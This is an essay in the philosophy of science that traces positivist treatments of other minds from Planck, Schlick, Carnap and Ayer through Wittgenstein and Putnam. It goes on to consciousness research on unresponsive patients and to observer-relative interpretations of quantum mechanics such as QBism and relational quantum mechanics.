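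Planck asked his readers to become strict positivists and accept the consequences. They must treat a table as nothing more than what they see and feel. If they tread on a worm, they see it squirm, but it makes no sense for them to ask whether it suffers, since people feel only their own pain. The same applies when a colleague grimaces. Planck admitted that this reasoning is consistent, but he argued that strict positivists cannot do science, because even the most gifted person could not build a comprehensive science from his own experience alone. If they accept other people's reports, they rely on experiences they have not had, and they must decide whom to trust.

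Planck's example was N-rays, radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot reported in 1903. Nobody could reproduce them, and physicists began to ignore them. But a strict positivist holds that sense impressions are never mistaken, so Planck thought the positivist had no reason to reject the impressions of an able and honest observer. Physicists who ignore N-rays assume that there is a world Blondlot was wrong about. Planck agreed with them, and said that anyone who assumes this has made "a jump into the metaphysical realm".

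Schlick, who had taken his doctorate under Planck in 1904, replied in *Positivism and Realism* (1932). He denied that positivists need to say that only sense impressions are real, a claim he considered as metaphysical as its opposite. He also pointed out that others could refute Blondlot because Blondlot had claimed more than that he had certain visual sensations. This is a good answer about N-rays, but it doesn't address the case of the worm, on which Schlick went almost as far as Planck's imaginary positivist.

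Schlick imagined showing a piece of green paper to another man and asking whether he sees the same green. The other man agrees that it is yellower than the carpet and bluer than the billiard cloth. But he might still be having the experience that Schlick would call red, or even one that Schlick would call a musical tone. As long as his experiences were related to one another in the same way as Schlick's, the two would never disagree about anything around them. Most philosophers who had noticed this said that other people very probably see the same green. Schlick thought this claim could mean only that other people sort and describe colours as he does. Connecting the two men's nervous systems would not help, because one of them would then be comparing two experiences of his own.

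Schlick held that to call two people's experiences alike is to say that the two people react alike. He defended this by comparing it with Einstein's definition of simultaneity for distant events. A person can notice that two of his own experiences are alike, but "alike" needs a new definition when the experiences belong to different people, and this was the only one Schlick could find.

The comparison is clever, but physicists lost nothing they needed when they gave up absolute simultaneity, which nobody had ever experienced. The nurse has experienced pain, and she hurries to get the morphine because she knows how it feels. Schlick found it strange that anyone should think a positivist cannot be a good parent, and no doubt many positivists were good parents. But if someone asked the nurse why she should relieve the man's pain, she would say that it hurts him as it would hurt her, which on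 Schlick's account means only that he behaves as she would.

### Excitement, firmness and toothache

*Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism* recounts that the Vienna Circle's 1929 manifesto dismissed the dispute about whether other minds are real, because neither side's claim could be verified. The Circle still had to say what "Mr. A is now excited" means, since that is not a philosophical claim of that sort. In the *Aufbau*, Carnap had defined other minds in terms of bodies. In *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932), he argued that every sentence of psychology has the same content as some sentence about a body.

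Carnap compared Mr. A's excitement with the firmness of a wooden support. Someone may infer that the support is firm from its colour and shape, and that Mr. A is excited from his face or handwriting. Either inference may be wrong, so its conclusion is about more than appearances. To call the support firm is to say that its microscopic structure lets it bear a light load without bending noticeably. Carnap held that to call Mr. A excited is to say that his body, especially his nervous system, is in a state that goes with a fast pulse and rapid breathing and would make him answer questions vehemently. He thought that psychologists who put an unobservable excitement behind this bodily state were making the same mistake as someone who put an invisible firmness behind the structure of the wood.

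An obvious objection is that Mr. A can tell people how he feels. Carnap replied that they must understand his statement before they can use it as evidence. A meaningless sentence would still be meaningless if letters in the sky spelled it out. When Mr. A talks about China, his hearers could in principle go there, but they could never check a report about a feeling that is more than a state of his body. Carnap concluded that they should treat what Mr. A says about himself as a sign of his physical condition, and that Mr. A's assertions differ at most in degree from the readings of a barometer.

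The comparison is less convincing from Mr. A's side, because he does not take his own pulse to find out that he is excited. Carnap held that Mr. A's own reports can also be translated into sentences about his body. One advantage of this view is that a nurse who says her patient is in pain and a patient who denies it contradict each other, which they could not do if "pain" meant one thing for her and another for him. But it also means that the patient makes a claim about his nervous system whenever he says that it hurts, even if he has never heard of nerves.

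Hempel gave a similar analysis of "Paul has a toothache" in 1935. He listed some of the conditions that would verify it: Paul weeps and makes certain gestures; when asked what is wrong, he says he has a toothache; a dentist finds a decayed tooth with exposed pulp; Paul's blood pressure and digestion change in certain ways; and certain processes take place in his central nervous system. A course worksheet, *Mini-Assignment for Hempel's "The Logical Analysis of Psychology"*, asks students whether these conditions are necessary for a toothache, sufficient, or both. Weeping and complaining are neither, since an actor can do both without a toothache and a stoical man can have one and say nothing.

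Philosophers usually describe all this as logical behaviourism, the view that statements about behaviour follow from the meaning of mental words. Crawford, in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*, argues that the positivists never held it. Nobody can discover that toothache affects blood pressure by reflecting on the word "toothache", and Hempel surely knew this. On Crawford's reading, Carnap and Hempel expected scientists to find out which states of the body go with which states of mind, and their translations depend on these discoveries. He seems right, and this makes their view much more reasonable. But then the translations do not explain what the nurse understands, since she understood "pain" long before anybody made the discoveries.

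Ayer's version in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) is closer to the textbook view. He held that he must define other people by the behaviour of their bodies, and ultimately by his own sensations, and that a conscious man differs from an unconscious machine only in perceptible behaviour. Uebel explains that Ayer started from the individual's own experience, and therefore wanted statements to be verifiable by the person who makes or hears them. By 1946 Ayer doubted his account of other people, but he was not convinced that it was wrong.

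### People who never groan

In *Brains and Behavior* (1963), Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" who think it shameful to show pain. After years of training, the adults never wince, scream or grit their teeth, however much something hurts. They will admit to being in pain, but in a pleasant and well-controlled voice. Putnam then imagined people who have hidden pain this way for so long that they no longer admit to it. They never mention pain and pretend not to know what the word means.

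This story contains no contradiction, so being in pain does not logically require any particular behaviour. Putnam compared pain to polio. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms, but the word refers to whatever normally causes them, and someone can have the disease without the usual symptoms. He thought pain is likewise what normally causes groans, and a cause is not made up of its effects.

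A behaviourist can reply that the super-spartans would groan if they stopped wanting to hide their pain. This is probably true, but "wanting to hide their pain" is itself a mental expression, so the behaviourist has to translate it into behaviour too. Someone who wants to hide his pain will keep still only if he believes that moving would give him away, so the translation must mention a belief. The behaviourist then has to mention wants again to say how that belief shows itself.

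Super-spartans, who feel pain but never show it, refute Ayer's 1936 view, which implies that they have no pain. They are a much weaker objection to Carnap and Hempel, who took account of the nervous system as well as behavior. Carnap had already considered such a case, and Crawford quotes him writing in 1938 that no known outward symptom is necessary for anger, because "a person of strong self-control" may be able to suppress them all. He added that anger is not the same thing as angry movements, just as an electric charge is not the same thing as the attraction of other bodies.

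Putnam also explained how someone might detect the pain. Scientists could discover a kind of brain wave that accompanies pain in ordinary people, and then find it in the people who never mention pain. This would be good evidence that they feel pain. The claim that they are in pain therefore meets the verification principle as a criterion of significance, and Putnam's story counts only against the theory that a statement's meaning is the way people check it. But scientists can learn which waves accompany pain only by studying people who groan or say that it hurts. They must then assume that the same waves accompany pain in people who do neither.

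### Starting from one's own case

The traditional justification for such assumptions is the argument from analogy, which Mill stated in 1865. He knew that in his own case a bodily change came first, then a feeling, then outward behaviour. In other people he observed the bodily change and the behaviour, and inferred the feeling in between.

This resembles ordinary inferences, but Mill had only one case to generalise from, and nobody can ever check the conclusion. *Other Minds* (2003), an MIT course handout, illustrates the first problem with an example from the British philosopher John Wisdom. Somebody sees lights behind the blinds across the street, hears cups clatter and concludes that the neighbours are having tea. The inference is persuasive because people have been in other houses at teatime, but it would not persuade somebody who had never left his own house. Carnap used matchboxes to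 illustrate the second problem. A man who finds matches in one box may infer that a similar box also contains matches, but he can open the other box to check. Carnap considered Mill's conclusion meaningless as well as uncertain because nobody could check whether another person had a feeling beyond the state of their body.

In *One's Knowledge of Other Minds* (1953), Ayer tried to save the argument by treating persons as he had come to treat times. It is an accident that a historian was not in Rome in 44 BC, and Ayer thought it was also an accident that the nurse does not meet the conditions for having this pain. It is logically possible for her to have any property used to describe the man, so his pain is not closed to her in principle. But a nurse who had all the man's properties, including his body and his history, would seem to be the man, and he already knows that he is in pain. Someone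 who watched Caesar die could report it to people elsewhere, but Ayer does not explain how the nurse could have the man's pain and still be learning about *another* person.

Wittgenstein thought that the argument from analogy wrongly assumes that a person who has felt pain already understands what it means for someone else to feel it. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he considered someone who says that to suppose another person in pain is just to suppose that he has what I have so often had. Wittgenstein replied that one might as well claim to understand "It's five o'clock on the sun" because it means that it is the same time there as it is here at five o'clock. People on earth tell the time of day by the sun's position in the sky, which cannot be done on the sun. Similarly, saying that another person has "the same" as I have had does not explain what it means for him to be in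 pain. Schlick had used Einstein's clocks to make almost the same point two decades earlier, but he concluded that "alike" needed a new definition. Wittgenstein suggested instead that people do not first learn "pain" by looking inward and then extend it to others. When a child falls over and cries, adults teach him to say "It hurts", so they apply the word to someone else from the beginning.

Wittgenstein also imagined that everybody has a box and calls whatever is in it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, or nothing, and people would still talk about beetles in the same way. So the word, if it has a use at all, does not name what is in the box. If people learned the word "pain" only by looking inward, the sensation would likewise be irrelevant to how they used the word.

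Many readers have taken this for behaviourism. Wittgenstein denied it and said that a sensation is "not a *something*, but not a *nothing* either!" The story depends on the beetles having no effects outside their boxes. If the boxes ticked, and ticked faster when shaken, people would have a good use for a word for whatever made them tick, even if they could not see it. Pains make people groan, so "pain" might work like this, as Putnam thought. But whether the thing in one box is like the thing in another would still be irrelevant to the word's use, and that was Schlick's question about green.

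Strawson, in *Individuals* (1959), denied that anybody could start from her own case. The nurse can think of a pain as *hers* only if she understands what it would be for a pain to be somebody else's, which requires her to be able to pick out other owners of pains. She can pick these out only as persons, who have both weights and feelings, and not as bare minds. So she must already have ways of telling from people's behaviour when they are in pain, and Strawson held that these must be more than signs she has found to go with her own pains. If this is right, someone who wonders whether anybody else has feelings is rejecting the conditions under which she can talk about her own.

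Stroud's objection to Kant also applies to Strawson, as Stroud argued in 1968. Strawson may have shown that the nurse must *believe* she can tell when others are in pain, but he would need a form of the verification principle to show that she can.

### The best explanation

Another approach, defended by the Australian philosopher Robert Pargetter in 1984, infers other people's feelings as physicists infer molecules, because they explain what we observe, rather than generalizing from a single case. The man in the next bed groans, sleeps badly, holds his side and asks for something stronger. If he is in pain, that explains all of this, and the nurse can predict that he will calm down after the morphine. He is also a human being, with much the same nerves as she has. She can reasonably conclude that he is in pain without being certain or feeling the pain herself, just as Perrin could conclude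 that molecules exist without seeing one.

This seems the best of the alternatives, and it suits an empiricist like Norton. Its weakness is that pain, unlike molecules, has a rival explanation. Physiologists can hope to follow the signal from the damaged tissue up the spinal cord to the brain and back down to the muscles, and explain every groan without mentioning how anything feels. Someone might then suggest that the man has all these processes but no feelings. He would behave the same either way, so no prediction could decide between the two accounts.

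Crawford describes how U. T. Place, J. J. C. Smart and others answered this in the 1950s by claiming that pains *are* brain processes, just as lightning was discovered to be an electrical discharge. If so, nobody can have the processes without the pain. But the evidence for the identity is that pains and brain processes occur together, and each person can compare the two directly only in herself. She extends the identity to others because it would be arbitrary to suppose that she is the only exception among billions of similar bodies. That is a good reason, but it is also a judgment about which account is simpler, and the strict verificationists said that such judgments are only a matter of convenience.

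### Patients who cannot answer

Some patients with severe brain injuries are something like Putnam's silent people. They open their eyes, sleep and wake, but do not respond to speech. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of such a patient, a 23-year-old woman, while asking her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through the rooms of her house. The two tasks activated different parts of her brain, the same parts as in healthy volunteers.

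Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported a much larger study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, in 2024. Six centres in several countries collected data on 353 adults. Examiners used a standard scale to see whether each patient visibly followed spoken commands. Researchers also asked patients to do mental tasks, such as imagining opening and closing a hand. They recorded the brain's response with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity at the scalp, or both.

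| Patients | Number | Brain response to commands |
|---|---|---|
| No visible response to commands | 241 | 60 (25 per cent) |
| Visible response to commands | 112 | 43 (38 per cent) |

Anyone judging by outward behaviour would consider the 60 patients unaware. But the figure of 25 per cent may not hold for such patients in general, because these were a convenience sample, the patients the centres happened to have.

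In the other row of the table, most of the people who could visibly follow commands did not show it in their brain signals, perhaps because they were tired or because the method is not sensitive enough. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. Suppose a doctor thinks it as likely as not that an unresponsive patient can follow commands, and that the test detects the ability in 38 per cent of patients who have it and never gives a false alarm. By the formula that historians can use for missing records, a negative result lowers the probability only from 50 to about 38 per cent.

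Researchers have to rule out automatic reactions and chance before treating a brain signal as an answer. Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity in Owen's patient automatically, but it lasted about half a minute, until the researchers told her to rest. In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues reported signs of command-following in the EEG of 3 out of 16 vegetative patients, but Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the recordings in 2013 and argued that the statistics did not support this. The most convincing cases are those in which patients give answers that others can check. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues told a man to imagine tennis for "yes" and walking through his house for "no", and asked him six questions, some about his family. He answered five correctly and gave no readable response to the other.

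A patient who does not understand language cannot pass any of these tests, though he may well feel pain. Silvia Casarotto and colleagues (2016) tested a method that requires no understanding. They sent a magnetic pulse into the brain and measured how complex the electrical response was. They first set a threshold with 150 people who could say, at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. Some of these people had looked unconscious but had been dreaming, either in sleep or under the drug ketamine. The threshold separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error. They then tested 43 patients who showed no sign of awareness, and 9 scored above the threshold.

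Under Ayer's 1936 rule this research would be meaningless, because the researchers are looking for awareness that behaviour does not reveal. Carnap would have welcomed it, but the method depends at every stage on people who can talk. If their reports were only noises, like the readings of Carnap's barometer, the researchers would have learned that one physical event goes with another, but nothing about whether anyone was conscious. They take the reports to be true, as nearly everybody does, and then extend the connection between the physical event and consciousness to patients who cannot report, much as physicists extend laws from their laboratories to the centre of the sun.

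### Can anyone test a theory of consciousness?

The extension is riskier in a general theory of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts influence one another as a whole. The theory implies that a system whose signals pass only forwards, with no loops, is not conscious, whatever it does.

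Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued against Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019). A network of 100 cells with loops, run for 50 steps, can be replaced by 50 copies of itself, each connected to the next, so that signals pass to the next copy instead of going round a loop. The new network has 5,000 cells and no loops, but for those 50 steps it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. A person whose brain was replaced with an unfolded version would say the same things and press the same buttons. Tononi's theory implies that she would not be conscious, yet experimenters who went by her reports would conclude that she was. So the theory is false if experimenters can rely on reports, and untestable if they can't.

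Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied in 2020 that the unfolding argument assumes that only inputs and outputs matter, which is behaviourism again. The reply is fair, but it does not explain how anyone could learn that an unfolded brain lacks consciousness.

In *Falsification and Consciousness* (2021), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel showed that the problem affects other theories. To test a theory, researchers use it to predict what somebody experiences from the state of her brain, and separately infer her experience from what she says or does. If a system's internal workings can change while its reports stay the same, then the predictions of a theory that depends on those workings will conflict with the reports in some possible system. If the theory's predictions depend only on the reports, the two can never conflict, so no experiment could refute it. Ayer's 1936 view has this second fault,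 because on that view a creature that behaves as if it were conscious is conscious by definition.

The conflict that Kleiner and Hoel describe arises in possible systems, and no human being has an unfolded brain. In human beings, reports vary with what happens in the brain, so experimenters can compare theories. Supporters of integrated information theory and its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory, did this together. Workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when their brains broadcast it widely, with the front of the brain playing a large part. The two sides agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted, and the Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in April 2025. The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and one and a half seconds, and recorded their brain activity by three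 methods.

The results counted against both theories, though each got something right. Tononi's theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as people saw the image, but they did not. The rival theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image disappeared, but there was mostly none. Activity at the back did last about as long as the image, as Tononi's theory required.

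Meanwhile, researchers had begun to dispute what such tests show. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. In March 2025 a large group of critics argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that the theory is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. They thought Cogitate and similar experiments test only additional assumptions about where in the brain consciousness arises. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the two sides were working in different paradigms, and that a science of consciousness should start from experience itself rather than from what systems do.

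The critics are repeating an old complaint, that a result about the back of the brain may support one part of a theory without supporting the rest, just as rain supports only the first half of "It is raining and the Absolute is lazy". But that complaint does not show that the theory's core claims are untestable in principle, as the critics said. Before Perrin, chemists could have said the same about the weight of an atom. Casarotto's threshold shows how evidence might accumulate, because ideas from integrated information theory inspired the measure, and it worked for dreamers who showed no outward sign of consciousness. However, a doctor can use it without believing the theory, and the result equally supports any other theory on which conscious brains respond in complex ways. Nobody has yet thought of an experiment on an unfolded network that does not start by assuming that the network's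 reports can or cannot be trusted.

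## Quantum mechanics read as a theory of observers' experiences

Positivism has long influenced physics. In 1925 the German physicist Werner Heisenberg founded quantum mechanics on relations between quantities that physicists can observe, at least in principle. Nobody had seen an electron orbiting inside an atom, so he gave up the orbit and worked with the frequencies and brightness of the light that atoms emit. According to Rovelli (2024), in *Can Alice do science and have friends, in a relational quantum world?*, Mach directly influenced both Heisenberg and Einstein.

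Stephen Hawking took the same attitude to whole theories in lectures published in 1996 in Hawking and Penrose's *The Nature of Space and Time*. He called himself a positivist and treated theories in physics as nothing more than mathematical models. He thought it "meaningless to ask" whether they match reality. In a passage quoted in *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025), he added that one can ask only that a theory's predictions agree with observation. He applied this standard to string theory, complaining that string theorists could make certain predictions only by borrowing general relativity. He wondered whether string theory was a genuine scientific theory.

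Hawking did not say whose observations he meant. This rarely matters, because everyone in a laboratory can read the same dial, but it may matter a great deal in quantum mechanics.

### Collapse as a change of mind

Some particles have a property called spin, which always comes out either "up" or "down" when physicists measure it along a chosen direction. Physicists calculate the probability of each result from a mathematical object called the quantum state. While nobody measures the particle, its state changes smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation. If a physicist measures it and gets "up", she replaces the state with one that makes "up" certain. Textbooks call this sudden change collapse. As Zwirn (2026) points out in *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, the theory does not clearly define measurement, so physicists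 cannot tell from it when to stop using Schrödinger's equation and apply the collapse rule.

QBists think this problem comes from taking the state to be something in the particle. QBism was originally short for Quantum Bayesianism, after the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Fuchs and Stacey (2025), in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, explain that a quantum state records what one agent expects to experience if she acts on the particle. When she sees "up", her expectations change, and nothing else has to collapse. Measuring one particle can change what she expects of another far away without any influence having to travel between them.

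On this view, the mathematics of quantum mechanics is advice about keeping expectations consistent. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of "up" if she measures a spin vertically and a 50 per cent chance if she measures it horizontally. She can make only one measurement, so ordinary probability theory allows her any figure for the diagonal halfway between. Quantum mechanics' Born rule requires 78 per cent. If she finds that figure absurd, she may revise any of the three until they satisfy the rule. Mach thought a law of nature was a summary of what happens, whereas Fuchs and Stacey think the Born rule is a guide to how people ought to bet.

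Zwirn objects that if a measurement only updates a physicist's knowledge, there must be something for her to know about, and quantum mechanics makes it very hard to suppose that the particle already had the value she finds. QBists reply that the result comes into being when she acts on the particle, but Zwirn complains that they do not explain how.

Critics have also accused QBists of solipsism. QBists answer that the world can surprise an agent. An agent who is certain of getting "up" may get "down", just as someone who is certain that her partner will never cheat on her may be wrong. *QBism, Where Next?* (2023) calls quantum mechanics "always a single-user theory", but each of us can be its user. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) reasonably concludes that a solipsist could accept QBism, but a QBist need not be a solipsist. This leaves open how one user can learn anything from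 another.

### Wigner's friend

The physicist Eugene Wigner raised the question in 1961 with a thought experiment:

1. A friend of Wigner's is in a sealed laboratory with a particle whose spin is equally likely to come out up or down. She measures it and sees, say, "up". For her, the spin is now up.
2. Wigner, outside, treats the whole laboratory as one undisturbed system and applies Schrödinger's equation to it. The result is a joint state in which his friend's seeing "up" goes with spin up and her seeing "down" goes with spin down, but neither result has occurred.
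3. Wigner could check his joint state by a measurement on the entire laboratory, if he had enough control over it. If the state is right, the laboratory will pass this test every time. If his friend had already put the laboratory into one of two definite conditions and he merely did not know which, it would pass only half the time.

Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019) describe this test in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations* and admit that it would be extremely difficult with a human friend. But the test shows that Wigner's state does not express mere ignorance, like not knowing which way up a coin is under somebody's hand.

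QBists see no conflict, because the state Wigner assigns covers only what he should expect to experience if he acts on the laboratory, for example by asking his friend what she saw. Wigner worried that this state implied she was in "suspended animation" until she answered him. Fuchs and Stacey reply that he can assign it and still believe that she is a person with experiences of her own, because the state doesn't describe what she saw.

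### Three assumptions that cannot all be true

It would be more natural to say that the friend saw one definite result, and that this is a fact for everybody. Bong and colleagues proved that if quantum mechanics applies to observers, at least one of these assumptions is false:

- **Absoluteness of observed events:** what an observer sees is a single real event, and not relative to anyone.
- **Locality:** a free choice in one place does not change the probabilities of events too far away for light to have reached them.
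- **No superdeterminism:** the experimenters' free choices are not correlated with earlier events.

The simplest case has one friend. She and a distant physicist, Bob, each receive one of a pair of entangled particles, and she measures hers. Wigner then either asks her what she saw or reverses everything that happened in the laboratory, which erases her record, and measures the particle himself in a different direction. Bob chooses between two measurements, B and B′. Wigner and Bob want their results to agree if Wigner asks and Bob chooses B, and to disagree in the other three cases.

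In the runs where the friend saw "up", let *p* and *p*′ be Bob's chances of getting "up" with B and B′, and let *w* be Wigner's chance of getting "up" if he reverses her measurement. By locality, neither man's chances depend on what the other chooses.

| Wigner | Bob | Goal | Chance of success, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | B | Agree | *p* |
| Asks | B′ | Disagree | 1 − *p*′ |
| Reverses | B | Disagree | (1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*) |
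| Reverses | B′ | Disagree | *w* + *p*′ |

The third limit holds because two results can differ only if at least one of them is "down", and the fourth because at least one must be "up". The four limits add up to 3, so the average chance of success is at most 75 per cent. The same limit applies when the friend saw "down". Without superdeterminism, "up" runs are equally common in all four cases, so the limit also applies to all runs together. But quantum mechanics predicts that Wigner and Bob can succeed about 85 per cent of the time.

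The argument assumes that the friend saw a result even in runs where Wigner later erased her record, but it does not assume that measurements nobody made have results. It therefore assumes less than John Bell's 1964 theorem, which physicists usually cite against the idea that particles carry predetermined measurement results.

Bong and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a photon's path played the part of the friend, and the results exceeded the limits. Few people would call a photon's path an observer, so the experiment leaves open whether quantum mechanics applies to observers. Some physicists think collapse is a real process that happens before anything as large as a person is involved. Bong and colleagues suggest testing this with an artificial intelligence running on a large quantum computer, and *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) describes a version of the theorem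 with a human-level AI as the friend.

Physicists who think quantum mechanics applies to everything have to give up one of the assumptions. Followers of David Bohm give up locality. QBists give up absoluteness, and so do believers in many worlds, who think that every result occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Rovelli also gives it up in *Relational Quantum Mechanics* (1996), which proposes that a quantity has a value only relative to some other physical system, which need not be a person. Anyone who gives up absoluteness can still follow Hawking's advice to compare predictions with observation, but has to specify which observer's observations they mean.

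### Evidence that nobody can share

Adlam (2022) argues in *Does Science need Intersubjectivity?* that physicists who give up absoluteness in this way also lose their evidence for quantum mechanics. She exempts believers in many worlds from this argument, though she thinks they have a similar problem.

Suppose Wigner's friend sees "up". Wigner then opens the laboratory, measures the particle himself and asks her what she saw. Quantum mechanics implies that the answer he hears will match his own result. But nothing in the theory makes either match what she saw, because relative to Wigner no result had yet occurred. He may find "down" and hear her say "down", while in her own experience she saw "up" and said so. Neither could ever discover the mismatch. Adlam calls this picture "island universes", a name borrowed from Jacques Pienaar. For QBists, the theory limits only what Wigner expects,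 so he might find one thing and hear another. But QBists too have no reason to think that what he hears is what she experienced.

Physicists believe quantum mechanics because many people have reported results that fit it. If those reports do not reveal what people experienced, a physicist has evidence about, at most, her own experiences. She could assume that other observers find the same regularities, much as everyone assumes that the future will resemble the past. Adlam replies that people have at least seen regularities last for a while, whereas nobody has ever had access to even one other perspective.

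Adlam extends the argument to memory. A physicist learns almost nothing about an interference pattern from one dot on a screen, so she needs records of thousands. If her earlier self counts as a different observer, those records may not match what that self saw, and she cannot confirm the theory even for herself. Nobody can prove that the past was as we remember it, but people normally assume that there was one past and that it caused their records. Adlam's opponents reject that assumption because of quantum mechanics, but without the assumption they have no reason to believe quantum mechanics.

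The argument about memory is weaker than the one about other people because it depends on treating a person at different times as different observers. QBists can reject this assumption and trust their memories as everyone else does. But Adlam points out that QBism's consistency rules apply only to beliefs someone holds at one time, so this trust has to come from outside the theory.

Adlam is criticizing people who think quantum mechanics shows that there are no facts independent of observers, or none that anyone could know. She has no complaint against physicists who use the theory without asking what lies behind it. Nor does she claim to refute the traditional arguments for phenomenalism, which do not start from quantum mechanics, so her argument does not weaken Hume's doubts about the stairs.

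### A postulate that links observers

Adlam and Rovelli (2022) proposed a repair in *Information is Physical*. Earlier versions of relational quantum mechanics held that comparing two observers' accounts is meaningless except from the viewpoint of a third. The paper replaced this rule with a postulate called cross-perspective links. Under this postulate, if the friend has measured something and nothing has since destroyed the information stored in her, anyone who measures the part of her that stores it will get a matching result. So if she saw "up" and Wigner asks her, he will hear "up".

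The postulate does not rule out Wigner's test on the whole laboratory, because the test destroys the friend's record and leaves nothing for Wigner's result to match. Quantum states also remain relative to observers. Adlam and Rovelli think that two observers can assign different states as harmlessly as two people can mean different women by "my mother". But they accept that, under the postulate, what happens when two systems interact is a fact for everybody.

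*Against (unitary) interpretation (of quantum mechanics)* (2024) objects that the cross-perspective links postulate contradicts the older postulates and introduces hidden variables. *Relational Quantum Mechanics with Cross-Perspective Links Postulate* (2023) had already made the charge of inconsistency in its subtitle, "an Internally Inconsistent Scheme". Adlam and Rovelli had already dropped one of the older postulates, so this charge succeeds only if the new postulate conflicts with those they kept.

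The postulate is metaphysics by the positivists' definition, because no observation of Wigner's could count against it. Whatever he hears from his friend will agree with what he finds, whether or not it agrees with what the friend saw. The postulate does not follow from the mathematics either, which is why Adlam and Rovelli had to add it. Yet it is an ordinary belief. Gauss relied on something very like it when he used Piazzi's log to find Ceres, as does anyone who reads a colleague's notebook. Adlam thinks that whoever adopts it should also explain why the results match. The obvious explanation is that both observers are dealing with the same thing, but then it is unclear why everything else has to be relative.

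In 2024 Rovelli defended relational quantum mechanics without the strong form of the postulate. *What Kind of Relationality does Quantum Mechanics Exhibit?* (2025) sets out a weaker form, in which the friend's result and Wigner's match relative to any given system. Rovelli thinks this weaker form only spells out what people mean by communicating. Nobody can test whether Wigner "really" heard what his friend saw, so Rovelli calls the question meaningless, like the question whether two distant events are "really" simultaneous. He compares Adlam's worry to that of someone who learns from Copernicus that the sun does not rise and concludes that there is no morning to get up for.

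Schlick had argued the same way about the green paper, saying that two people's experiences are alike if they react alike. Rovelli, however, also argues that Wigner can learn laws of nature from his friend, because results are relative but laws are not. This assumes that the results she gets, relative to herself, follow the same laws as his. Wigner cannot test this, just as he cannot test whether they saw the same spin. The founding assumption of his theory, Rovelli says, is that other systems are observers too, so he keeps one untestable claim about other perspectives while dismissing another as meaningless.

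### What QBists say about agreement

Schack (2023), in *When will two agents agree on a quantum measurement outcome?*, addresses the same difficulty in reply to another critic, Andrei Khrennikov. He regards agreement as something people have to work for. A physicist inspects her colleague's equipment, asks how he set it up and judges how competent he is. Suppose she decides that, whatever the state of the particle, he is exactly as likely to report a given result as she is to get it. If she then measures the particle first and gets "up", she assigns it a new state that makes "up" certain, and to be consistent she must be certain that he will report "up".

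This explains why physicists expect their colleagues to agree with them. But it is about the report a physicist will hear from her colleague, and Adlam asked whether that report matches what he experienced. Fuchs and Stacey seem content to leave that open. In their account, a QBist tells her colleague her beliefs, never facts, and he combines them with his own before answering.

*French on London and Bauer, and QBism* (2025), a reply to the philosopher Steven French, argues that nobody can describe observers from outside, and that this is not solipsism as long as observers can share part of the world. Adlam would ask how a QBist could know that they do share it. *What is Physics For?* (2026) says that, for QBists, the objective is whatever stays the same across a community of agents. That definition is sensible, but the community's members can apply it only if they can compare their findings.

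*Reading Convivial Solipsism* (2026) answers Adlam on behalf of Convivial Solipsism, an interpretation that Zwirn developed. Despite its name, the interpretation allows that there are many observers. Each of them meets colleagues, reads papers, repeats experiments and corrects mistakes within a single perspective. According to the paper, science needs nothing more, and belief in one set of facts behind all the perspectives is extra metaphysics. Carnap could have said much the same about his two geographers. But Wigner would find his own perspective just as coherent if his friend had seen something different, so its coherence gives him no reason to think that quantum mechanics holds for her.

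Fuchs and Stacey hope to go beyond experiences and find a notion of measurement that does not depend on people. Small acts of creation, which they call "little bangs", would then be going on everywhere all the time. They admit this is speculation. If they are right, some events are not the experience of any physicist, and Adlam thinks the evidence for quantum mechanics requires something of this kind. Fuchs and Stacey would still have to show that these events make one person's results match another's.
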